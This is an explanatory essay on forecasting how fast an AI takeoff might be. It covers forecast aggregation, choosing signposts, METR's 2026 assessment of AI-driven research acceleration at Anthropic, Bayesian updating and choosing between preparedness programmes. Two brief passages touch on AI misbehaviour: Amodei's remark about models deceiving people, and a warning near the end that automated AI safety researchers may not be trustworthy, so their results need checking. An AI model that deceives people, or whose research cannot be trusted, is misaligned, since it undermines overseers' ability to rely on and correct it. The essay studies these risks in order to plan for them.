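Extremising means combining the forecasts and then moving the result further from 50%, as the Good Judgment Project did. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the reason with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each learn that one past flip came up heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. The combined answer should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 3/4 if they saw different flips, because there is then twice as much evidence. Both experts report 2/3 in either case, so someone who sees only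 their forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

These are the results of each method for five invented forecasts of 2%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 60%.

| Method | Result | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 27% | Conflicting models, or experts of whom only one is right |
| Median | 25% | Many forecasts, some of them possibly careless |
| Average of log odds | 20% | Careful forecasters whose extreme answers reflect evidence |
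| Average of log odds, multiplied by 1.5 to extremise | 11% | Careful forecasters with separate evidence and a record of excessive caution |

Extremising a combined forecast means pushing it away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model of forecasters with different information, a small push is more likely to improve one common kind of average than to worsen it. It also shows that improvement isn't guaranteed.

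A further difficulty for takeoff is that the right direction to adjust a combined forecast depends on where the forecasters started. Suppose two people with separate evidence both arrive at 35%. If both began at 10%, each found evidence for a fast takeoff, and combining that evidence gives about 72%. If both began at 60%, each found evidence against it, and the combined answer is about 16%. Extremising, which moves a forecast away from 50%, would lower the 35% in both cases. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore includes the starting probability in its method, and allows for moving a forecast towards 50% as well as away from it. There is no agreed starting probability for a fast takeoff, and the best-known forecasters have read much of the same work, so there is little justification for extremising their answers.

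The long-range forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders support the same conclusion, though the sample is small. Tetlock and colleagues compared simple averaging with a more elaborate method that tries to combine separate pieces of information. The elaborate method did best over five and ten years, but simple averaging did slightly better over 25. They suggest that specialised knowledge may still help forecasters over the shorter periods, while disagreements over 25 years may be mostly random error, which averaging removes.

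### Forecasts that share data or authors

Several forecasts that agree may contain little more evidence than one. In the GiveWell comments, Cotton-Barratt gives an example with two models, A and B, and a slight variation on A. Suppose A and its variation both give 80% and B gives 15%. Averaging A and B gives 47.5%, but counting the variation as a third forecast raises the average to 58%, although almost nobody would call it new information. He suggested splitting A's original weight between A and its variation, which returns the average to 47.5%.

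Takeoff forecasts can easily share people, data or assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, and also advised the Centre for Future Generations. Davidson co-wrote several of the estimates of the software loop, two of which start from the same data on image recognition. Sceptical forecasts can overlap too, for example if they all rely on the shortage of chips for experiments.

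A reader can avoid the problem by grouping forecasts that share a mechanism, a dataset or an author, giving each group one weight, and dividing that weight among its forecasts. In the running example, the software loop gets a total weight of 0.35, no matter how many papers describe it. An independent measurement of the returns to software R&D might justify raising w, but another paper that reuses the image recognition data would not.

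Averaging forecasts helps less when they overlap, and a statistical formula gives a rough estimate of how much less. If n equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent forecasts.

### One strong argument or many weak ones

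Holden Karnofsky's GiveWell essay bears on how much weight to give a forecast that relies on one chain of reasoning. He argues that people make better decisions when they consult many separate perspectives and limit the influence of any that is very uncertain, however dramatic its conclusion. He calls this cluster thinking and contrasts it with sequence thinking, in which a person makes a best guess at each step of a single model and accepts whatever conclusion follows.

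Karnofsky's main objection to sequence thinking is that one bad step can ruin the result. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, justified having his body frozen after death with ten claims, each of which he gave a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of one claim were one in 100,000, his combined estimate would be 50,000 to 80,000 times too high. Karnofsky adds that successful prediction systems usually combine several models. He also thinks expert opinion and past experience often reflect considerations the person making the argument has not thought of.

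*Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, by a former GiveWell employee, reports that highly effective people, apart from mathematicians and members of the forum Less Wrong, hardly ever rely on one relatively strong argument. This is a personal impression, and the writer had not yet checked a similar claim about venture capitalists.

An objection to averaging is that it can dilute the one correct argument. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the loop model, at 80%, and to four comparisons with past technologies, at 10% each. The combined probability is 24%, and the loop model's weight stays at one fifth however good its evidence becomes. If researchers measured the model's inputs well enough to justify a w of 0.9, the mixture formula would give about 74%.

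Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that cluster thinking would fail less often, but would fail when most is at stake. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought the mistakes it prevents include plainly irrational ones with serious consequences. But his own experience includes a real example of dilution. He admits in the essay that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, such as giving to poor countries rather than rich ones, and that he had underestimated how much research supported them.

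Nick Beckstead asked why Karnofsky did not weight each model by its probability of being right. Karnofsky answered that this would be correct if only one of the models could be true, but that most perspectives are overlapping ways of looking at the same problem. Cotton-Barratt described two opposite ways to combine models and said that neither one's assumption can be right. One assumes that exactly one model is correct, and the other assumes that each model gives independent information.

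Much of the disagreement over whether to rely on many arguments or one disappears once the conditions for each are clear. Using many arguments works best when each is weak, they come from separate sources, and the situation resembles earlier ones. One argument deserves most of the weight when people have tested its steps thoroughly and it explains why the other arguments fail. Karnofsky accepts this for some science and engineering, where a long calculation can be more reliable than anything else available. Having many arguments can also help someone avoid changing their mind because, as Helen Toner pointed out, they can produce another argument when they lose one. A reader with ten reasons for a forecast should therefore adjust it whenever one of them fails.

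The software loop model falls between these conditions. Its argument has few steps and gives a reason why past technologies may be a poor guide, but its most important inputs are still partly guesses. The mixture formula handles this better than a vote among perspectives does, because it uses the loop model's forecast unchanged, weighted by the probability that the model is right. Comparisons with past technologies then inform the forecast for the case where the model is wrong.

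Karnofsky was also writing about choosing actions, and he says that cluster thinking often produces a decision without settling what to believe. Limiting how much an uncertain argument affects a decision can be sensible even if the argument's probability stays the same.

### Common errors

A vivid story can lead a reader to give its mechanism too much weight. If a reader raises w from 0.35 to 0.5 after reading *AI 2027*, the combined probability rises from 0.38 to 0.475. If the story supplied no new evidence about the loop, its vividness alone added those 9.5 percentage points. The story should share the weight of the mechanism it depends on.

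Multiplying the 0.8 chance of a fast takeoff if the loop model is right by the 0.35 chance that it is right gives 0.28. Using 0.28 as the total assumes that a fast takeoff is impossible if the model is wrong. Using 0.8 makes the opposite mistake, because it ignores the chance that the model is wrong. Assuming a 50% chance of a fast takeoff in the cases where the model is wrong is no safer, since it would raise the total to about 0.6 without evidence that a fast takeoff is that likely.

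**Choosing w to reach a wanted answer.** With the other figures fixed, changing w can produce any probability from 15% to 80%. Someone who wants 50% needs a w of about 0.54, and someone who wants 20% needs about 0.08. Either value can look reasonable after the fact. Ord and colleagues warn that modellers who hope for a particular result tend to find it, and recommend having one team assess the risk while another argues against its conclusions. A reader working alone can write down w, with reasons, before calculating anything. They can also imagine that the same model, with the same evidence, had given a fast takeoff a 5% chance. If they would then trust the model more or less, they are basing w on the model's answer rather than on its evidence.

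## Deciding what evidence should change the weights

In the running example, the 0.38 chance of a fast takeoff depends mostly on w, the probability that the software loop model is accurate enough to rely on. Most of the daily news about AI should not change w. People who decide in advance which observations would change w, and by how much, are less likely to overreact to other news.

### What makes a signpost useful

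A signpost is useful only if the rival forecasts give it different probabilities. Suppose the loop model gives a 95% chance that AI will write nearly all the code at leading companies by the end of next year, and a forecast based on the chip shortage gives 90%. If AI reaches that point, the odds on the loop model rise by only about 6%, however much attention the event gets. If it doesn't, those odds halve, but that outcome is unlikely under both forecasts.

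A signpost also has to resolve early enough for people to act on it. If superintelligence arrived within a year of the automated coder, that would settle the argument about takeoff speed, but too late for anyone to prepare. The most useful signposts therefore concern the period before AI takes over the research.

Finally, the criteria must be set beforehand, because people tend to see support for their own forecast in ambiguous results. Even written criteria can leave a lot to judgement. For example, Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as requiring that AI capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI automation be a plausible cause.

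According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. By November, the company had written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already done so. Whoever applies the criteria must choose an index of progress and a baseline period, and decide which causes are plausible.

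### Value of information

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning the answer to a question before deciding. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of happening, and an unprepared organisation would lose 10 units if it did. Preparing uses 5 units and prevents the loss. Without more information, the organisation should not prepare, because its expected loss is 4 units, less than the 5 that preparing uses.

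Suppose a study is equally likely to raise the probability from 40% to 60% or lower it to 20%. If the probability rises, the organisation prepares, at a cost of 5 units. If it falls, the organisation does nothing and has an expected loss of 2. Its average loss is 3.5, compared with 4 without the study, so the study is worth 0.5. If preparing cost 7 units, neither result would change the decision, and the study would be worth nothing to this organisation.

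A shocking event can also be a poor signpost if it is very unlikely. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and would raise the probability of a fast takeoff to 95%. Waiting for it is worth only 0.045 units, less than a tenth of the study's value. A forecaster looking for signposts should therefore consider both how likely each outcome is and how much it would change the forecast.

### The conditional-trees study

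Hundreds of AI forecasting questions already exist, but few are designed to resolve a larger disagreement. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would significantly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened.

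The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. One is whether AI systems will take certain rights away from large numbers of people by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if the event happened and if it didn't.

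McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The table gives some of the highest scores as a percentage of the maximum possible value of information.

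| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take rights away from many people | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A major project to align superintelligence succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

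The ratio of nine is large partly because the platform questions scored so low. Even the best new question had only about 6% of the maximum value, so a single event is unlikely to settle a disagreement about AI risk.

The evidence is also limited because eight people provided the ratings, often very quickly, and many of the events had low probabilities or distant deadlines. The scores depend on how much the superforecasters expected to change their minds, but they may react differently when an event happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as questions begin to resolve in 2030.

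The study was about extinction, so its best questions may reveal little about takeoff speed, but its method would transfer more easily. An interviewer could ask forecasters for the chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year, then ask what they could observe before then that would change their answer. Writing 75 questions took a lot of work, and the researchers recommend only one or two per interview in future.

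### Attaching questions to scenarios

Scenarios can show what might happen without showing which future is becoming more likely. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining them with forecasts of specific events. For each imagined future, analysts write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would give early signs that it was approaching.

Their example is a set of four futures for China. Questions about the most successful future include whether China will control a particular disputed island, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network will overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If the forecasts all move in the same direction, the United States might reconsider its strategy.

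Scoblic and Tetlock want each question to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. They also want the questions in a cluster to cover different subjects, so that analysts don't rely too heavily on one event. People are poor at recognising important events when they happen. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of journalists ignoring the original paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR in 2012.

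Question clusters can give decision-makers some warning before events happen, for example when good forecasters raise the chance of an event from 10% to 20%. However, Scoblic and Tetlock support their proposal with arguments and examples, and don't test whether clusters improve decisions. Their question about whether China's growth would exceed 10% may be a weak signpost. If growth that fast was very unlikely even in a successful China, we would learn almost nothing from a "no".

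RAND, an American research organisation, and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned a similar idea into a method with five steps.

1. Define the decision, the people it concerns and the period it covers.
2. Write scenarios, identify the forces behind them and the signals that would reveal those forces, then turn the signals into precise questions. Keep the questions with the highest value of information.
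3. Arrange the questions on a map that connects each one to its signal and force.
4. Follow the forecasts as they change, and revise the scenarios when a result contradicts an important assumption.
5. Brief decision-makers, then repeat the process as part of their regular planning.

The fourth step matters because a surprising answer may mean that the scenarios themselves are wrong. If software progress stopped for a reason that none of the scenarios included, moving probability between them would be a mistake.

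### Signposts for takeoff speed

For takeoff, the method starts with where the forecasts differ. *AI 2027* and a forecast of slow progress might both predict that AI will do most programming, so questions about programming do little to distinguish them. They differ more on what happens when researchers have plenty of AI labour but not many more chips.

| Question | If the software loop is strong | If chips limit progress |
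|---|---|---|
| Does software progress keep getting faster while computing power grows at its usual rate? | Probably | Probably not for long |
| How much faster does a team make progress with ten times the AI labour and the same chips? | About 2.5 times | Hardly faster at all |
| As AI becomes more capable, how quickly does it improve at choosing experiments? | Quickly | Too slowly to make up for scarce chips |
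| Do companies need less time to build each new generation of AI? | Yes | Only slightly |

The figure of 2.5 comes from Davidson and Houlden's equation for the software loop. Each question would still need a deadline, a measure and someone to judge the answer. A forecaster would also have to give every answer a numerical probability under each forecast, because words such as "probably" do not determine how far w should move.

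### Measurements from 2026

Most direct measurements of AI's effect on AI research come from the companies doing the research. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research led by Claude, its AI model, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. However, it used its own models to make the ratings, and a larger share led by Claude does not necessarily mean faster research.

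Surveys of staff are even harder to interpret. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff answered informal polls with little effort and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

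METR's time horizon can no longer show whether AI is improving steadily or accelerating. The best models have reached the limit of its tasks, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable.

The strongest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmark scores.

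According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

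*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. After allowing for further sources of error, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3. Most of the benchmarks use tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

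Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. That analysis would be useful, but it should not count as a second independent measurement, because it would come from the same company and probably use much of the same data.

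METR also disagreed with part of what Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. Outside reviewers can therefore change how a signpost resolves, even when the company wrote the criteria.

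### What the doubling implies

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from greater computing power as well as better software. If software normally provides half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to advance three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own estimate for software is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

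Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes labour and chips matter about equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas. Her estimate, which she calls very uncertain, is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the staff polls are too weak for the agreement to add much support.

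Small changes in the starting figure change the result of this calculation a lot. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration and software for half of normal progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a labour speed-up of about 2 to 18 times, before allowing for easier ideas running out. Assuming that labour replaces chips less easily would raise those figures further.

The doubling is some evidence against a severe shortage of chips at the current level of automation. If extra labour were already almost useless without more chips, AI could hardly have produced such a large speed-up. METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this and had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The shortage could still become serious when AI labour grows a hundredfold.

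The case for a fast takeoff depends on whether the acceleration compounds, with each gain producing a larger one. Cotra says that if it does, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similarly short extrapolation seriously but lists several ways it could fail, including errors in the estimates and undiscovered bottlenecks.

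METR's published index isn't enough to show whether the acceleration is compounding. Rodriguez describes a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A steady new slope could mean that AI gave research a single boost. It could also mean that AI is helping more and more, because ideas get harder to find and progress would otherwise slow. One year of scores from a few models is too little to distinguish these explanations.

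For now, the finding is stronger evidence about when takeoff will start than about how fast it will be. Faster research today should bring the automated coder closer under almost any forecast. It also justifies raising w only if there is reason to think the doubling was more likely if the loop model is right than if it is wrong. There is, because a forecast built around scarce chips would have predicted a smaller speed-up. But how much to raise w depends on the probabilities each forecast gave beforehand, and few people had written them down.

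### Experiments that could separate the forecasts

One proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improved AI software. Companies normally give more chips to their best teams or most promising projects, so without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of the chips from the effect of the people.

The result could change forecasts of the software loop considerably. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, r falls to a third of its usual estimate on a fixed stock of chips. An r of 1.4 would become about 0.5, well below the acceleration threshold of 1. If computing power matters much less, r could stay above 1.

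A related experiment could keep the chips fixed and vary AI labour. Under Davidson and Houlden's equation, a team with ten times the labour should progress about 2.5 times as fast. If a further tenfold increase produced almost no gain, the equation would overstate how well thinking can replace experiments. Even a clear result would apply only to the range tested, but full automation might multiply labour by thousands.

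Other experiments could test how well improvements found in small training runs work in large ones. If most carry over, researchers can make progress with few chips. A controlled comparison of training methods and data would also help, because software that improves mainly through better data might not keep improving when AI labour becomes plentiful. Few organisations have enough computing power to run such tests at the scale of the leading models.

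Research taste needs its own tests. On the AXRP podcast, Eli Lifland suggested that researchers could test how well AI predicts the results of experiments or thinks of new ideas. For example, they could give several generations of AI the plans for 100 unpublished experiments and ask which would work. Comparing the AIs' answers with those of human researchers would show how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

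Predicting results is only part of research taste. An AI could be good at judging experiments people had chosen but poor at thinking of the right experiment itself. A longer test could let an AI choose a series of experiments within a fixed computing budget, then compare its progress with that of human teams. This would cost more but come closer to the work the forecasts describe.

### Updating the running example

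Suppose a forecaster chooses this signpost in advance: software progress at leading AI companies does not speed up over the next year, although AI does a growing share of the research. The signpost has a probability of 0.5 if the loop model is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. The 0.5 is fairly high because progress is hard to measure and a strong loop might take more than a year to show. These figures are assumed, like the others in the example. The observation would be less favourable to a fast takeoff than METR's findings were.

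If the observation occurs, Bayes' rule gives the new model weight:

w = (0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.65) = 0.175 / 0.695 ≈ 0.25

The numerator is the chance that the loop model is right and the observation occurs. The denominator is the chance that the observation occurs, whether or not the loop model is right. Putting the new weight into the mixture formula from the previous section lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from about 0.38 to 0.31.

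| Result after one year | Chance beforehand | New w | Probability of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress gets no faster | 0.695 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Progress gets faster | 0.305 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The probabilities after the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 0.38. Forecasters can use this to check that their updates are consistent. Lowering the probability after slow progress but leaving it unchanged after fast progress would be a mistake, because slow progress can count against a fast takeoff only if fast progress counts in favour of it.

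The table also gives the signpost's value of information. Before the year begins, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.235, and learning the result reduces it to about 0.226. That improvement is about 4% of what the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether a fast takeoff will happen, so a year of evidence can be worth collecting even though most of the uncertainty remains.

Unreliable measurements should move the forecast less. If the index of software progress is wrong 20% of the time, a report of no acceleration has a probability of 0.5 if the loop model is right and 0.68 if it is wrong. The loop model's weight then falls to 0.28 instead of 0.25, and the chance of a fast takeoff falls to 0.33 instead of 0.31. The same reasoning applies when a company has removed part of the evidence from public view.

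Several signposts can move the forecast further, but only if they provide separate evidence. Three independent observations as strong as this one would reduce w to about 0.12 and the chance of a fast takeoff to about 0.23. If all three came from the same benchmark index, they would count as little more than one observation, and w should stay near 0.25.

An observation can also change the forecasts in the formula. After a year without acceleration, someone might decide that even a correct loop model should give a fast takeoff a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8. With w at 0.25, the combined probability would be 0.29. The running example keeps the two forecasts at 0.8 and 0.15, so its updated probability remains 0.31.

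## Using the result to choose research and plans

The probability of a fast takeoff helps people decide which work to do first, but the most likely future need not get the most effort. An action's value depends on how likely each future is and how much difference the action would make in it. Suppose a slow takeoff is twice as likely as a fast one. If a year of preparation for a slow takeoff would cut risk by 1 percentage point in that future, and a year of preparation for a fast takeoff would cut it by 5 points in that future, then preparing for the fast takeoff reduces expected risk two and a half times as much.

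### The decision in the running example

An organisation wants to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe and can fund one of two programmes. Programme A might prepare emergency measures for a takeoff of under a year, and programme B might build institutions for a slower one. A cuts the risk by 2 percentage points in a fast takeoff and by 0.2 points otherwise. B cuts it by 0.3 points in a fast takeoff and by 1 point otherwise. These figures, like the others in the example, are assumed for illustration.

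If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected reductions in risk are

A: 2p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 1.8p

B: 0.3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.7p

The two are equal when 2.5p = 0.8, so A is better when p is above 0.32.

| Probability of a fast takeoff | Programme A | Programme B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.76 points | 0.78 points | B |
| 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Equal |
| 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.73 | A |
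| 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.64 | A |

At a probability of 0.38, a fast takeoff is less likely than not, but A is still the better choice because choosing A makes so much difference if one happens. After a year in which software progress does not speed up, the probability falls to 0.31 and B becomes better.

The reversal matters less than it seems, because B's advantage at a probability of 0.31 is only about 0.02 points. The programmes would be equal at a model weight of 0.26, and the update lowered it to 0.25. If the index of software progress were wrong 20% of the time, the probability would fall only to 0.33, and A would stay ahead.

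Waiting a year for the signpost before choosing would therefore gain the organisation little. Using unrounded figures, the chance to switch to B adds about 0.01 points, just over 1% of what A should achieve. If the delay would lose more than that, the organisation should start A now and reconsider when the result arrives.

### Narrow margins

Changing the estimates of what each programme achieves can change the choice as easily as changing the forecast can. The next table varies these estimates one at a time.

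| Assumption | A is better above | Choice at 0.38 | Choice at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.32 | A | B |
| A cuts risk by 1.5 points in a fast takeoff, not 2 | 0.40 | B | B |
| B cuts risk by 0.8 points otherwise, not 1 | 0.26 | A | A |
| A is ready in time for only 60% of fast takeoffs | 0.47 | B | B |

The last row shows the effect of a deadline. Emergency measures that take three years to prepare are useless if takeoff starts in two, so the estimated benefit of a programme has to account for the chance of finishing it in time. An organisation that has only guessed at the 2 points would do better to refine that estimate than to spend months refining its probability of a fast takeoff.

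The calculation also assumes that every dollar is as useful as the last, which makes it best to put the whole budget into whichever programme is ahead, even slightly. In practice the best projects usually get money first, and later money goes to weaker ones. Suppose each programme's benefit rises with the square root of its budget, so a quarter of the money buys half the benefit. The best plan then gives A about 59% of the budget at a probability of 0.38 and about 48% at 0.31, so the update moves about a tenth of the budget instead of all of it. An equal split comes within half a per cent of the best result at both probabilities. At 0.38 it achieves about 1.14 points, compared with 0.88 for A alone.

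Splitting resources has limits too. If a project needs a team of a minimum size, half that team may achieve nothing, and an organisation that splits its budget among ten programmes may run all of them badly.

Looking for a decision that no plausible probability would change is often more useful. The ranges tested when combining the forecasts gave probabilities from 0.17 to 0.60, so any choice whose break-even point lies outside that range can go ahead without further argument about takeoff speed. Suppose a third programme, C, improves the security of AI companies and cuts risk by 1.6 points in a fast takeoff and 0.9 points otherwise. C is second best in either case, but it has the highest expected benefit at every probability from about 0.07 to 0.64, which covers the whole tested range.

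### Preparing for a fast takeoff first

Eli Lifland told AXRP that people can deal with slower takeoffs later, which would mean that work on them today makes less difference. In a slow takeoff, more people will notice the problem, understand it better and have years to respond, so much of what programme B does now might happen anyway. If later efforts would have supplied half of B's benefit in slower takeoffs, its contribution there falls from 1 point to 0.5, and A becomes the better choice at any probability of a fast takeoff above 0.15. The entire plausible range is above that, so if Lifland is right about how much can wait, the exact probability hardly affects the choice.

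However, some work to prepare for a slow takeoff can't wait. Lifland himself put about 70% of his probability on takeoffs of a year or more. A treaty, a new regulator or a change to the tax system can take a decade to arrange, and power may be harder to take away from a few companies or officials once they have it. The Centre for Future Generations also concludes that AI will probably disrupt society even if progress is slow, because wide adoption of existing AI could change the nature of work and reshape institutions. If everyone assumes that somebody will deal with these problems later, nobody may do so in time.

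Haste can also do harm. A government that expects superintelligence within two years might pass a law written around today's models, give emergency powers to a badly designed agency, or rely on the first safety method that seems to work. If takeoff lasts fifteen years instead, the country may be stuck with those choices.

Public warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Suppose programme A includes a loud campaign about imminent superintelligence, and a slower takeoff leads politicians to ignore the same experts afterwards. If this lowers A's effect in slower takeoffs by 0.4 points, from a benefit of 0.2 to a harm of 0.2, the break-even probability rises to 0.41. Giving a probability instead of a date reduces the damage but does not eliminate it, since many readers of *AI 2027* remembered only the year.

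Fast takeoff should get more attention than its probability alone would suggest. This argument best supports quiet preparation that would still be useful if takeoff were slow, and least supports irreversible laws and dramatic public predictions.

### Which work should come early

Toby Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk gives more precise guidance than "fast takeoff first". People understand a danger poorly when it is far off, so narrowly targeted early work is likely to be aimed at the wrong thing. Early effort is more useful for changing a field's direction while that is still easy, learning, and increasing the number of people who will work on the problem. Narrow work becomes more valuable as the danger gets closer and people understand it better.

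Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons similarly about slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

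A fast takeoff makes timing harder, because people may have only months in which they can see the danger clearly. Work that takes longer than that has to start before the danger is clear, even if the details are still uncertain.

| Work | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, treaties and inspection systems | Now | They can take longer to arrange than a fast takeoff would last |
| Training researchers and evaluators | Now | The benefits grow over several years |
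| Measuring how much AI speeds up research | Now | Later measurements need an earlier baseline |
| Fixing the faults of a particular model | When the model exists | Researchers cannot yet know which faults it will have |
| Research that automated AI could do cheaply | Mostly later | People still need to prepare ways to check the results |

Some early work on how to check an AI's research is valuable even to someone who expects AI to do most safety research. Readers could wrongly conclude from the last row that doing safety research by hand now is wasteful if AI will soon do a year of it in a week. But the AI may not be trustworthy, and in a fast takeoff companies may use its labour to make AI more capable instead.

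### Planning without agreed probabilities

A group that has to agree on a plan may never agree on how likely a fast takeoff is. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed for long-term policy, starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan in many different futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan to handle those conditions and compare the versions. The group only has to discuss the likelihood of futures in which the plan would fail.

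One way to compare plans is by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan for the future that happens. In the example with three programmes, A's largest regret is 0.8 points, which occurs if takeoff is slow and B would have been better. B's largest regret is 1.7 points, which occurs if takeoff is fast. C's largest regret is 0.4 points. Someone who wanted to minimise the largest regret would choose C, and wouldn't need to give either future a probability.

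The planners still have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and adding one strange future can change the answer. B's regret of 1.7 points would count fully even if a fast takeoff had only a one-in-a-million chance.

Scenario planning for AI governance has the same limit. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures, since neither experts nor forecasters predict AI reliably. The planner picks a few uncertain features, such as when advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Two features with three possibilities each give nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time.

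The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law that had five variables and 486 possible combinations, so the researchers examined each variable separately. That saved work but hid interactions, which can be important. For example, ten extra years before advanced AI might be very valuable if making it safe is hard, but might mostly delay its benefits if making it safe is easy. Another study had 14 variables and over 15 million combinations. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to group the answers into four scenarios, so the scenarios are no more reliable than those experts' forecasts.

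Most strategies will work only in some scenarios, as Convergence Analysis admits, so the planners still need some forecasts. But they need them only for the scenarios in which the leading strategies give different results, so they have fewer forecasts to debate.

### Plans with triggers

A plan with triggers specifies in advance what someone will do if a particular event occurs. It suits people who disagree about the future but can agree on how to respond to evidence. A sceptic accepts the emergency measures because she expects never to need them, and a more worried colleague is willing to wait before using them because they are already prepared.

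A useful trigger needs an observable event, a threshold, an action and someone with the authority to act. The organisation in the running example could promise to move a tenth of its budget from A to B if software progress does not speed up within a year. It should not make its whole budget depend on the 0.32 threshold, because it would then close and reopen programmes whenever the probability moved between 0.31 and 0.33. If switching is costly, it could switch to B only when the probability falls below 0.27, and back to A only when it rises above 0.37.

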